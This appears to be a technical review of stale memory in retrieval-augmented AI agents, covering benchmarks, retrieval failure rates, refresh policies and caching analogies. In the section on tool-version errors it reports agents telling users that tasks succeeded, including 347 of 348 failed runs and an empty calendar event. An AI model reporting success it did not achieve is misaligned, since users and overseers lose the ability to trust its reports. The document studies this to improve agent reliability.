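# Stale memory in retrieval-augmented agents: detecting when a stored fact contradicts a new tool result

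## What a stale memory is

A stale memory is a fact that an AI agent saved when it was true and keeps after it has stopped being true. For example, an agent might look up the price of a software subscription in March, save it, and quote it to a customer in June, days after the vendor raised the price. The agent looked up, saved, and retrieved the price correctly, but its answer is wrong because nobody checked the price again between March and June.

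### From language model to memory store

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The parameters do not change after training, so new information reaches the model only through its context, the text it receives each time it runs.

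An agent is a language model that can also act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent observes something, chooses an action, and then observes what the action changed. An action can be a plain sentence to a user or a tool call. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs it against a price list, a package registry or a file. The answer, called the tool result, comes back into the context as text.

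Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is another way to fill the context. Before the model answers a question, a search step finds relevant stored passages and adds them. The search usually relies on embeddings. A separate model turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meaning or wording get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way, then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows in space. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls towards 0 for unrelated texts.

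A memory store applies much the same machinery to the agent's own past. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) defines agent memory as a subsystem outside the model that the agent reads before it decides and writes to afterwards. Hu and colleagues divide the work into formation (turning raw material such as tool results into notes), evolution (merging notes, resolving conflicts between them, and discarding some) and retrieval. Stale memories mostly result from failures in evolution, but the problem appears at retrieval.

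### One price, from lookup to wrong answer

On 3 March a user asks an agent to compare subscription plans. The agent calls a price tool, which returns $40 a month for plan P, and saves the sentence "Plan P costs $40 a month." On 1 June the vendor raises the price to $50, but the agent receives no notice of the change. On 10 June someone else asks what plan P costs per month. The system embeds the question, finds the saved sentence closest to it, and places that sentence in the context, so the model answers $40.

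The similarity score could not have prevented this. The person asking does not know the price, so the question names only the plan. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) calls such a question value-agnostic. It resembles the stored sentence because both mention plan P and its cost, and those words match an outdated sentence as well as a current one. *PACMI* (2026) makes the same point about agent memory in general: a stale memory can stay highly relevant to the question, so the system keeps retrieving it.

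A second lookup does not necessarily help. Suppose the agent calls the price tool again on 20 June, gets $50, and saves a second sentence. The store now holds two sentences that differ by one number. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, gives the example of a timeout of 1,800 seconds that later becomes 3,600. The two statements are very close in embedding space, so a search for the timeout returns both. Ranking them by similarity is then close to random. In Murshed's test on real facts that had changed, it put an outdated version first 53% of the time. If both sentences reach the model, it has a contaminated context, which is one that holds a current and an outdated version of the same fact.

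The two sentences share a fact key, which identifies the fact apart from its value. Here the key is "plan P, monthly price", and the values are $40 and $50. A system that detects the shared key can supersede the older value, which means marking it as replaced and then either deleting it or keeping it as history.

A note can also go stale when no newer note shares its key. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't mention commuting, but it makes any plan that relies on cycling doubtful. In the price example, suppose the agent also saved "Ten seats of plan P fit the $450 monthly budget." That was true at $40 a seat but is false at $50, and the note doesn't state a price per seat that a new tool result could contradict.

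### Where outdated values come from

An agent that quotes an old price may have got it from the model's training, a document or its own notes, and the fix depends on the source.

A model's knowledge of prices stops at the date its training data ends. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) points out that nobody can directly look up, update or delete a single fact inside a model's parameters. The practical course is to put a newer value in the context and hope the model uses it instead of the old one.

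Documents are easier to repair because people can edit them. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) notes that RAG mostly draws on human-written text, such as web pages and knowledge bases. Such text also goes out of date. AWS's guidance page *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information* warns that a knowledge base nobody refreshes after launch becomes a source of wrong answers. For prices, inventory and system status, it rules out caches and recommends a live tool call to the authoritative source.

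The agent's own notes are the main subject here. No publisher issues corrections to them, and usually no person reads them. But when a value arrives, the agent can save its provenance with it: which tool returned it, for what request, and when. The agent can then repeat the call, which it can't do for a price imperfectly stored in the model's parameters.

Much of the older testing concerned the model or the documents. Murshed distinguishes whether a model is up to date with the world from whether an agent that has stored both the old and the new value retrieves the new one. Documents and notes are harder to separate, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that RAG and agent memory have been converging. If an agent summarises a two-year-old web page today, its note will have today's date but a two-year-old price, and will look current unless it records its source.

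### When two values contradict each other

"Plan P costs $40" and "Plan P costs $50" contradict each other only if they describe the price at the same time. The main version of Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, is that a thing cannot have and lack the same property "at the same time" and "in the same respect". A price of $40 on 3 March and a price of $50 on 20 June are consistent with this principle, and both observations remain correct for their dates.

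A stored fact can go stale when it is written in the present tense without a date. Someone who reads "Plan P costs $40 a month" in June will take it as the June price, and only on that reading does it conflict with the $50. "On 3 March plan P cost $40 a month" stays true, but it doesn't answer the question people usually ask, which is what the plan costs now. A check for stale memory therefore has to find two different values of one fact that the system treats as current at the same time, not just two different numbers.

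Replacing the old value can be either an update or a revision. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (online edition 2009), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish an update, which follows a change in the world, from a revision, which corrects a mistaken description of an unchanged world. If the vendor raised the price in June, the agent should update, and a March invoice for $40 was right. If the tool misread the page in March and the price had been $50 all along, the agent should revise, and the March invoice was wrong. The store contains the same two sentences in either case. Strictly, the $40 price is stale only if the vendor raised it, since a misread price was never true.

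### Valid time and recorded time

To distinguish these cases, the system needs two dates for each value. Valid time is when the value holds in the world, and recorded time is when the system saved it. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) calls recorded time "transaction time" and defines it as the period from when the database stores a fact until someone logically deletes it.

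Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, uses a payroll example to explain why a system needs to record both when a fact was true and when it was believed. A company runs its payroll on 25 February, when its records show that an employee earns $100 a day. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 from 15 February. The company now believes the rate on 25 February was $211, but a tax inspector may want to know that it believed the rate was $100 when it printed the cheque. On 4 April the company finds out that the raise had actually been to $255, so it had believed an incorrect rate of $211 for almost three weeks.

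The subscription price works the same way. Assume that the tool result of 20 June also gives the date of the increase, 1 June.

| State of the store on | Date the question is about | Price in the store | True price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 10 March | $40 | $40 |
| 10 June | 10 June | $40 | $50 |
| 20 June | 10 June | $50 | $50 |
| 20 June | 10 March | $40 | $40 |

The second row is the stale memory. The third row covers the same day but gives a different price, because the agent has since learned of the increase. In the last row the old value is the right answer, which is why *PACMI* argues that stale memories are not always useless. Someone checking a March invoice needs the $40 price, and a system that had deleted it could not provide it.

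Real tool results often omit the date a fact became true. A price lookup, for example, tends to return only today's price. The agent can then establish only that the price was $40 on 3 March and $50 on 20 June, and that it changed at some point in the 109 days between. Recorded time is exact because the system sets it, but the agent often has to guess the valid time, even in a memory like Yadav's that borrows its two-date design from databases.

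### Stale answers, fabrications and the word "hallucination"

Researchers disagree about whether the $40 answer of 10 June is a hallucination because they differ on what a model's output should be compared with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in its context. It treats factuality, whether the output matches the world, as a separate property. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 games. The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. By contrast, a model hallucinates when it is asked about a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist and describes the shop's unique collection of novels.

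The same reasoning applies to an agent's notes, since a retrieved note is part of the context. The stale answer of $40 is faithful to its source but false. If the store had contained nothing about plan P and the agent had replied "$35", that answer would have been a fabrication because it had no source.

Other writers use "hallucination" more broadly. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts divergence from known real-world facts as "factuality hallucination", which includes every stale answer. Chen and colleagues explicitly list outdated memories among "memory hallucinations". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition has shifted and notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures. Even the narrow definition is hard to apply when the context holds both $40 and $50 and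 the model answers $40, because one passage supports the answer and another contradicts it. Bang and colleagues say only that inconsistent input can lead to hallucination. It seems best to count the $40 answer as stale, since the user receives an outdated price.

Saying that a check "reduces hallucination" makes two claims, that the agent gives fewer stale answers and that it fabricates less. A check that compares a stored $40 with a fresh $50 could plausibly reduce stale answers. It is much harder to see how it would reduce fabrication, because when the store has no note about plan P, the check has nothing to compare. It might even do harm. If the check wrongly flags a current value as outdated and removes it (a false drop), the model has no source for the next question and may either report that it has no price or invent one. Bang and colleagues similarly note that declining to answer prevents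 hallucinations without adding knowledge, while supplying facts improves factuality. Yadav scores stale errors and fabrications separately, and any test of a freshness check should do the same.

### What an answer can turn out to be

On 21 June, with the price at $50, someone asks the agent what plan P costs per month. The possible outcomes are these.

| Outcome | Example | What the answer gives |
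|---|---|---|
| Current | "$50 a month" | The right fact with the value that holds now |
| Stale | "$40 a month" | The right fact with a value that used to hold |
| Miss | "$25 a month", which is the price of plan Q | The wrong fact |
| Abstention | "I have no reliable price for plan P" | No value |
| Both values | "$40 or $50 a month" | The current and the outdated value together |

Murshed applies the terms "stale" and "miss" to the passage that the search ranks first, and calls a context or an answer "hedged" when it names both values. Hedged answers vary widely in quality. "It was $40 and has been $50 since June" is a good reply, but "$40 or $50" leaves the user to find out which price is current. A fabricated "$35" needs its own category. It resembles a miss, and the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the figure appears in the agent's sources.

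Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, sort answers a little differently, into latest, stale, unknown and other. Their scoring could count a stale answer as correct because it accepted any answer that contained the right string. "Rugby union", the outdated value, passed because it contains "rugby", the new one. A price checker that looks for "50" will accept "$500" for the same reason. More broadly, they argue that the contents of the context and the contents of the answer need separate labels, since a model can have the current value in its context and still reply with the old one.

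## How outdated values reach an agent's answers and actions

An old price reaches a customer only if search puts the old note in the model's context and the model then uses it. Researchers have measured these two errors separately, and both are common enough to matter.

### How often search returns the old version

Murshed built StaleBench to measure how often search ranks an outdated version of a fact first when the question doesn't contain the value, as in "What does plan P cost now?" Its facts come from TempLAMA, a dataset that records facts such as who held a post or played for a team in each year from 2010 to 2020. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database. Of 5,839 facts, Murshed kept the 892 that had exactly one value in each year and changed at least once. They cover nine kinds of fact, including employers, sports teams and heads of government.

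Each value becomes one sentence in the store. In Murshed's example, "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" arrives first and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" later. The store keeps the year separately from the sentence's text. Each test question asks for the current value, and the correct answer is the one Wikidata lists for the final year, so the search scores don't affect the labels. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

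| Search method | Current version first | Outdated version first | Wrong fact first | Both versions in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 46.4% | 53.0% | 0.6% | 97.4% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 40.0% | 59.2% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

BM25 is a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. BM25 and embedding similarity both found the right fact more than 99% of the time and failed only at choosing the current version. Most of the test facts had two versions and a few had more, so picking a version at random would give an outdated one about 52% of the time. Embedding similarity did no better than random picking.

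These rates apply to facts that have changed and whose new value is already in the store. The share of all answers that are stale also depends on how many facts change and how often people ask about them.

Embedding similarity did worse on facts that had changed more than once. It ranked the current version first only 28.9% of the time for the 45 test facts with three or more versions, compared with 48.2% for facts with two. A price that changes every month would soon have three or more versions. Making the store larger had little effect. When Murshed added 6,083 statements about other facts, the current version still ranked first 46.2% of the time.

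Shortened names had a much larger harmful effect. People tend to introduce something by its full name and shorten it afterwards, so Murshed ran a version of the test in which the first statement about "Marcelo Ebrard" uses the full name and later ones use only "Ebrard". The question still uses the full name, so it most resembles the oldest statement. Embedding similarity ranked an outdated version first 86.8% of the time, and keyword search did so 92.5% of the time. An agent's notes could easily follow this pattern. If the first note reads "Acme Analytics plan P costs $40 a month" and the second reads "P is now $50", a question about Acme Analytics plan P will tend to retrieve the first.

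Installing a memory product doesn't necessarily help. On 150 of the facts, plain similarity search ranked the current value first 46.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for Mem0 (release 2.0.11) and 34.7% for Graphiti with its default search.

A question can also contain the old value, as in "Since plan P is $40, can we afford twelve seats?" Search may then rank the outdated note higher because it shares a number with the question. Chao and colleagues included such questions among the 1,200 in their benchmark and found that models often accept the outdated assumption.

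### What an outdated statement does to the answer

Since the top five results usually include the current value, a careful reader could still get the answer right. Murshed gave the five statements that similarity search ranked highest to two models, without dates. The current value was among them for 98.5% of the questions, yet Qwen2.5 14B answered only 55.8% correctly and GLM-4.6 only 61.1%. (Showing the year beside each statement raised both to about 96%.)

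Poikarayil and colleagues tested whether an outdated statement does more harm than an irrelevant one, since any extra text might distract a model. They used a benchmark of numbered statements in which each statement replaces any lower-numbered one it conflicts with. For each of 74 questions, they built two contexts of four statements. One contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other had the outdated statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. They used the same prompt for both, telling the model that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones.

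Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the outdated statement was also included, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 of the resulting errors across the two models, the model gave the outdated value.

Part of that drop may come from the models' prior knowledge, because most of the "outdated" values in this benchmark are true in the real world and the "current" ones are invented. For example, one pair of statements moves the capital of France from Paris to Harare. The models' training therefore favors the old value, and Qwen2.5 got none of the 74 questions right when it was given no statements. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an old statement from the effect of prior knowledge. A model wouldn't have learned a private quote of $40 in training,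 though it might have learned the old list price of a famous product.

Retrieving more text also lowered accuracy, so it is a poor defence against a stale value. Poikarayil and colleagues used keyword search to fill the context with either about 4 or about 34 statements. With the larger context, Qwen2.5's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was present every time. When there was a longer history to search, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. In the first test, the smaller context already contained the outdated statements, so the extra text didn't introduce them. Accuracy dropped by 13.5 points on questions with an outdated statement and by 11.5 points on those without one, which suggests that the added length reduced accuracy in general.

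Outdated documents have a similar effect, and here the newer value is the true one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Wherever a fact had changed, a language model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer. They tested models on 10,000 of the benchmark's 96,124 questions, scoring a correct answer 1, an admission of not knowing 0, and a wrong answer −1.

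Their results allow a comparison similar to the four-statement test. In the first case, the model receives seven passages. One contains the current answer, and the other six are distractors, which cover a similar subject but don't contain the answer. In the second case, an outdated passage replaces one distractor.

| Model | Score with six distractors | Wrong answers | Score with one outdated passage and five distractors | Wrong answers |
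|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 4.6% | 63.9 | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 6.0% | 49.2 | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 4.6% | 33.4 | 20.9% |

The harm occurred even though each passage included its last-modified date and the model had instructions to prefer recent information. Without date weighting, search returned a current document in the top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%.

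The models scored worse when search found only outdated passages than when it found neither the outdated nor the current version. They often said they didn't know when they had nothing relevant to read, but gave a confident wrong answer when they had an outdated passage. This result depends partly on the scoring, which penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Preferring an abstention to a wrong answer also makes sense when the question is about a price that someone is about to pay.

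All three models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so little can be inferred from the size of these drops about a model released in late 2026. Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen2.5-7B in the four-statement test, which may mean that newer or larger models are less easily misled by old statements. Tests on more recent models, described below, still find the problem.

### When the agent rewrites its own notes

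An agent could avoid holding two versions of a fact by keeping one short set of notes and rewriting it after every conversation, but it may then lose the fact altogether. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this approach on 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each question concerns a fact that a user states in one conversation and changes in a later one.

In the full-context condition, the model reads the relevant conversations and then answers. In the other, it reads them one at a time, rewrites a note of at most 300 characters (about fifty words) after each one, and then answers from the note alone.

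| Model | Full context | Own notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% | 27 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% | 15 points |

gpt-5.4 got 13 questions right from the full text but wrong from its notes, and only one the other way round, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0033). The table supports Patel's conclusion that a stronger model doesn't close the gap. It gives less support to the further claim that accuracy from notes climbs far more slowly than accuracy from the full text. Between the weakest and the strongest model, accuracy rose by 14 points from notes and 10 points from the full text.

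When Patel increased the history from about 2 conversations to about 48 on 25 of the questions and kept the 300-character limit, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%, because the model gained four correct answers and lost four others. Twenty-five questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from more space. The added conversations were irrelevant to the questions, so the test shows the effect of a longer history, not of more frequent changes. Without a full-context run at 48 conversations, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the notes.

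Many of these errors aren't stale answers. When asked where Rachel had moved, gpt-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, although the correct answer was the suburbs. When asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, an agent replied that the user hadn't mentioned any. In both cases, the notes had dropped the fact. Patel reports that most errors came from notes that had either lost the fact or failed to overwrite it, but doesn't count the two separately. The 15-point gap is therefore an upper limit on the additional stale answers, and the actual number is probably well below it.

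Patel then tried to fix the problem by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 invented conversations and rewarding it whenever it answered with the current value. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and the number of correct answers on the 78 real questions rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This was a single training run, and Patel doesn't claim that the six-question gain is statistically significant. The result makes training worth another try, but it is too early to rely on it.

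Figures for commercial products are scarce. Patel quotes OpenAI's own evaluation of ChatGPT's memory, which reports 75.1% success at updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test or its data.

### A price error, from note to refund

An agent that can take actions can issue a refund, place an order or change a setting based on a stale note. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that follows stored values into tool calls. Its customer-support tasks include refunds whose amount changes between sessions.

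1. A customer and the agent agree on a partial refund of $30, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. The memory store saves the amount.
2. In a later session they revise the amount to $45, and the store saves that as well.
3. In a third session the customer asks for the refund without naming a figure. Search returns both notes.
4. The agent calls the refund tool with $30. The tool accepts the call, and the customer receives $15 too little.

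A program checks the final state of the database, so a polite or plausible reply gets no credit. Other tasks work the same way but involve addresses, configuration settings, and the software version to restore after a bad release.

In one set of runs with embedding search, the latest value was among the retrieved notes in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In the transcripts, the agent asked the user, picked the old value, or averaged the two. Averaging $30 and $45, for example, gives $37.50, an amount nobody agreed to. The true share of ignored values may be a little lower than these counts imply, because when a person relabelled 100 cases, they found seven in which the agent had used the value but the labelling program had missed it, typically because the value was in another format.

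The next table gives success rates with embedding search on tasks whose facts had changed.

| Agent model | Refunds and addresses | Settings and rollback versions | Meetings and dinner plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 70% | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 95% | 30% |

Each figure comes from at most a few dozen tasks, and the refund figure for gpt-4.1-mini ranged from 45% to 90% between repeated runs. But all three models scored 100% when they could read the complete transcripts in order, so they could do the tasks but failed when search returned old and new values together. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 also did better on the support tasks with full transcripts (100%) than with embedding search (75%).

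An agent can fail to complete a refund for reasons other than a memory failure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75% on the support tasks even with full transcripts. It quoted the remembered amounts correctly but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, and a company worried about fraud might agree.

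### A version error, from first success to empty event

Outdated knowledge of a tool can make an action go wrong in the same way. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules a calendar event and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", which is correct at the time. The service then renames the field "guests". On the next request, the agent receives a tool definition that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The service ignores the unknown field, replies that it has accepted the request, and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that the event is scheduled.

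Xu and colleagues designed their test services to accept outdated requests without returning an error message, and there is some evidence that real services do too. They cite a study in which four out of five production endpoints (the addresses at which software calls a service) ignored an unrecognised parameter. They also found that priority 1 means "highest" in some interfaces to Todoist, a to-do list application, and "lowest" in others.

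Across six models, agents new to a task succeeded 88–100% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents with experience from before the change succeeded 26–49% of the time, reaching the top of that range when the tool definition already listed the new field or value. These experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation, and at most 6% searched it before their first change to the data. One noticed that a field was gone from the definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

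In the calendar example, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also had agents write a memory file for a new session to load. Between 60% and 73% of those files contained the old field or value. Across the three kinds of saved memory they tested, outdated experience lowered success rates by 20 to 30 points relative to valid experience, compared with 53 points when the experience stayed in the conversation. Saved notes seem to do less damage than a full record of the earlier call, perhaps because agents with notes searched the documentation more often, though Xu and colleagues did not test the reason.

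Even a recently checked value can be outdated. *ERRAND* (2026) describes a simulated agent that fills orders and stores facts about the items. At step 503, it rechecks one item's value and correctly confirms it as "short". The value changes at step 641. By then the agent has used its remaining checks on something less important, and at step 720 it fills an order using the old value and the customer rejects the delivery.

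Agents may also fail to check notes from earlier sessions. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives a simulated purchasing agent such notes and tells it that they are "generally reliable", although a newer rule has replaced one of them. According to the summary by Xu and colleagues, agents limited to two of six possible checks rarely looked at the source record, while agents allowed four checks looked at it in 88.7% of cases.

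### Incidents on record

All the cases so far come from experiments. A brief search found no public record of an agent acting on an outdated price or package version that it had stored itself, though three reports come close.

The best-known case concerns Amazon's shopping site. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames its own systems for letting a user error spread. Amazon's account is first-hand, but the company is defending its reputation. The account also describes a stale document and a human action, not an agent's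 own notes.

In the blog post *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval*, melodykoh describes their own agent, which had stored a decision and could retrieve it but "just remembered the wrong version of it." This is the same failure as the $40 note, except that the stale item was a decision rather than a number.

The third report, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026), does involve a price. A customer of the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap had a subscription that cost $66 for 48 rolls. The company emailed the customer a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, when it meant 48. The customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed it, and the company suspended the agent. The price was wrong from the start rather than stale, so rereading the email would have returned the same mistake.

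The lack of incident reports is weak evidence that stale prices rarely cause harm, because such errors are hard to notice. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, the agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs, which gives a user little reason to complain. Purchases also leave few records. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well merchants' websites serve AI shoppers, points out that the agent holds the only record of the terms it saw when it decided to buy. If that record contains only "$40", with no source or date, an investigator can't tell whether the website displayed $40 that day or the agent took the figure from an old note.

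## Deciding when to fetch a fresh value

An agent can't find a contradiction until it has two values to compare. On 10 June the store held only the $40 note, so the agent couldn't have found the error by checking the store. It needed to call the price tool again. But each call takes time and may cost money, and most calls would only confirm the price the agent already had.

### What a check is worth

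Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the note is to be outdated and how much harm an error would do. In a simple model, a value changes at random moments at a constant average rate r. The chance of a change in a very short interval is then r times the interval's length. Multiplying the chances of no change in all the short intervals since the lookup gives exp(−rt), the probability that a note of age t is still current. The note is therefore outdated with probability 1 − exp(−rt).

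If a price changes once every 30 days on average, a nine-day-old note has rt = 9/30 = 0.3 and about a 26% chance of being outdated.

A check is worth making when this probability, multiplied by the loss from acting on an outdated value, exceeds the cost of checking. For a loss L and a cost c, the break-even age is −ln(1 − c/L)/r. The next table uses the same 30-day average and a check that costs $0.02.

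| Loss from an outdated price | Probability at which a check pays | Break-even age |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.04% | 17 minutes |
| $1 | 2% | 14.5 hours |
| $0.10 | 20% | 6.7 days |
| $0.02 or less | None | Never |

The $50 loss might come from an order that the customer can't cancel, and the $0.10 loss from a wrong figure in a casual answer that someone soon corrects. A two-day-old note is good enough for the casual answer but not for the order. Decision theorists call the expected saving from a lookup the value of information. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) covers verifying memories according to the action they support, and cites Howard's 1966 paper on the value of information.

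Real prices don't change at a constant rate, as the model assumes. If a vendor only changes prices on the first of the month, a note saved on 31 May may be wrong the next day, while one saved on 2 June will stay correct for four weeks. Rates also differ between facts. Suppose half of a vendor's plans never change price and the other half change every 15 days on average. The average rate is still one change per 30 days, but a nine-day-old note has a 45% chance of being outdated if the plan's price changes and no chance if it never does.

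The loss is usually a guess too, since it depends on the action and on how far the price has moved. A rough guess is often enough. If the loss from a bad order were $5 instead of $50, the break-even age would rise from 17 minutes to about 3 hours, but an agent holding a note from last week should still check the price.

The formula also holds only if the agent uses the value it fetches. Mishra and Mishra's agents often had the latest value in their context but acted on something else. If an agent used the fresh price only half the time, a check would prevent only half the losses, and the break-even age for a $0.10 loss would rise from 6.7 days to about 15.

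### Four refresh policies

A developer who can't estimate a rate and a loss for every fact can choose a simpler policy.

| Policy | When the agent looks up plan P again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always check | Before every answer | Most lookups confirm the stored price |
| Fixed lifetime per kind of fact | When the note is older than the limit for prices, say one day | Misses changes within the day |
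| Expiry date stored with the fact | After the date on which the vendor's offer ends | Few sources supply such a date |
| Check before an irreversible action | Just before placing an order | Ordinary answers can be outdated |

The choice between the first two depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose people ask about plan P 20 times a day, or 600 times a month, a lookup costs $0.02, and each stale answer costs $0.10.

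| Policy | Lookups per month | Stale answers per month | Total cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | 600 | 0 | $12.00 |
| One-day lifetime | 30 | About 10 | About $1.60 |
| Seven-day lifetime | About 4 | About 65 | About $6.60 |

The one-day lifetime is cheapest, even though the break-even age for a $0.10 loss was 6.7 days, because the break-even formula counts only the answer the agent is about to give, but each lookup here also corrects later answers. If a stale answer cost $50, the one-day lifetime would cost almost $500 a month and checking every time would still cost $12.

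Published lifetimes for agent memory may not measure how long a fact stays true. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts personal facts into eleven categories and gives each a half-life, ranging from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity. Financial facts, such as a rent that rises from $950 to $1,100, get 5 days. After one half-life, a fact's time-based weight in the search ranking falls by half, but the system doesn't look anything up again. If these half-lives described how fast facts change, people would change employers about every 27 days and rents would change about every week, so they would be poor limits for deciding when to refresh a fact.

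It is also unclear how much separate lifetimes help with ranking. When Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories and kept only generic rules for replacing and expiring facts, the share of correct answers hardly changed (−1.7 points, 95% interval −6.0 to +2.7), but the share they classed as confabulated rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. Removing the categories also changed how the system searched, so this result can't be attributed to lifetimes alone.

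When a fact contains an expiry date, that date is more reliable than a lifetime. In *Fortunate Recall*, the note "Flight at 6am tomorrow" expires after the flight, and a deadline gains weight as it approaches. Most prices have no known end date, so expiry dates can supplement lifetimes but rarely replace them.

### How web caches handle the same problem

Web browsers make a similar decision whenever they reuse a saved page. *HTTP Caching*, the official standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, covers caches, or local stores of earlier responses. A server can give a response a freshness lifetime, for example 3,600 seconds, during which the cache may reuse it without contacting the server. Fielding and colleagues call a response "stale" once its lifetime has run out, even if the page hasn't changed.

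A response's age is the time since the server generated or last confirmed it, not the time since the cache received it. A price that spent ten minutes in another cache and then five in the agent's store is fifteen minutes old. An agent that records only the time of its own tool call would underestimate the price's age by ten minutes.

When the server gives no lifetime, the cache may estimate one. A typical choice is 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a price page unchanged for 60 days gets a lifetime of six days. If such a page changes about once every 60 days, the constant-rate formula gives a 9.5% chance that it will change within those six days.

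Once the lifetime has run out, the cache can make a conditional request. If the server's first response included an ETag, a label for that version of the content, the cache sends the label back. The server then replies with either "304 Not Modified", which lets the cache keep its copy, or the full new content. An agent can save the ETag with the note to avoid downloading a long document again when it hasn't changed. But the label covers the whole response, so if a vendor edits only the description of plan P, the server may send everything again, and the agent still has to compare the old and new prices to see that they match.

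A cache that can't reach the server may sometimes serve an expired response, but if the server marked that response "must-revalidate", the cache must return an error instead. Fielding and colleagues reserve this mark for cases where skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, "such as a silently unexecuted financial transaction". An agent could follow the same principle when its price tool is down. It could tell a customer that plan P cost $40 on 3 March, but it shouldn't place an order at that price.

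Caches must also forward any request that might change something, such as an order, to the server rather than answer it with a saved response. After a successful change, they must remove the saved response for that address or check it before using it again. Similarly, an agent that has just changed a configuration setting should stop trusting its old note about that setting.

### Getting the price or version at the moment of action

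Two new standards for shopping agents separate the price a buyer sees while browsing from the price they pay. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) specifies how shopping platforms, including agents, communicate with sellers. In UCP's *Catalog Capability*, catalog prices reflect the seller's current terms but are not commitments, and "checkout is authoritative". Platforms should not reuse a catalog response in another session without checking it again. An agent that followed this rule would have rechecked its March price before quoting it in June.

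UCP's *Checkout Capability* provides an operation that returns the latest state of a purchase in progress. A checkout session expires six hours after its creation unless the seller sets a different expiry time. This limits how long the session lasts but doesn't guarantee that the price will stay the same until then.

UCP also lets a platform send an assumption with an order so the seller can test it. In one example, a platform's outdated data lists fasteners as sold by the pound, but the supplier sells them by the kilogram. The platform orders 2.75 pounds and names the unit. The seller can convert the order to 1.25 kg and attach a warning, or reject the change and name the correct unit. It can't silently treat 2.75 pounds as 2.75 kilograms. This exposes the outdated fact even if the platform never looked it up.

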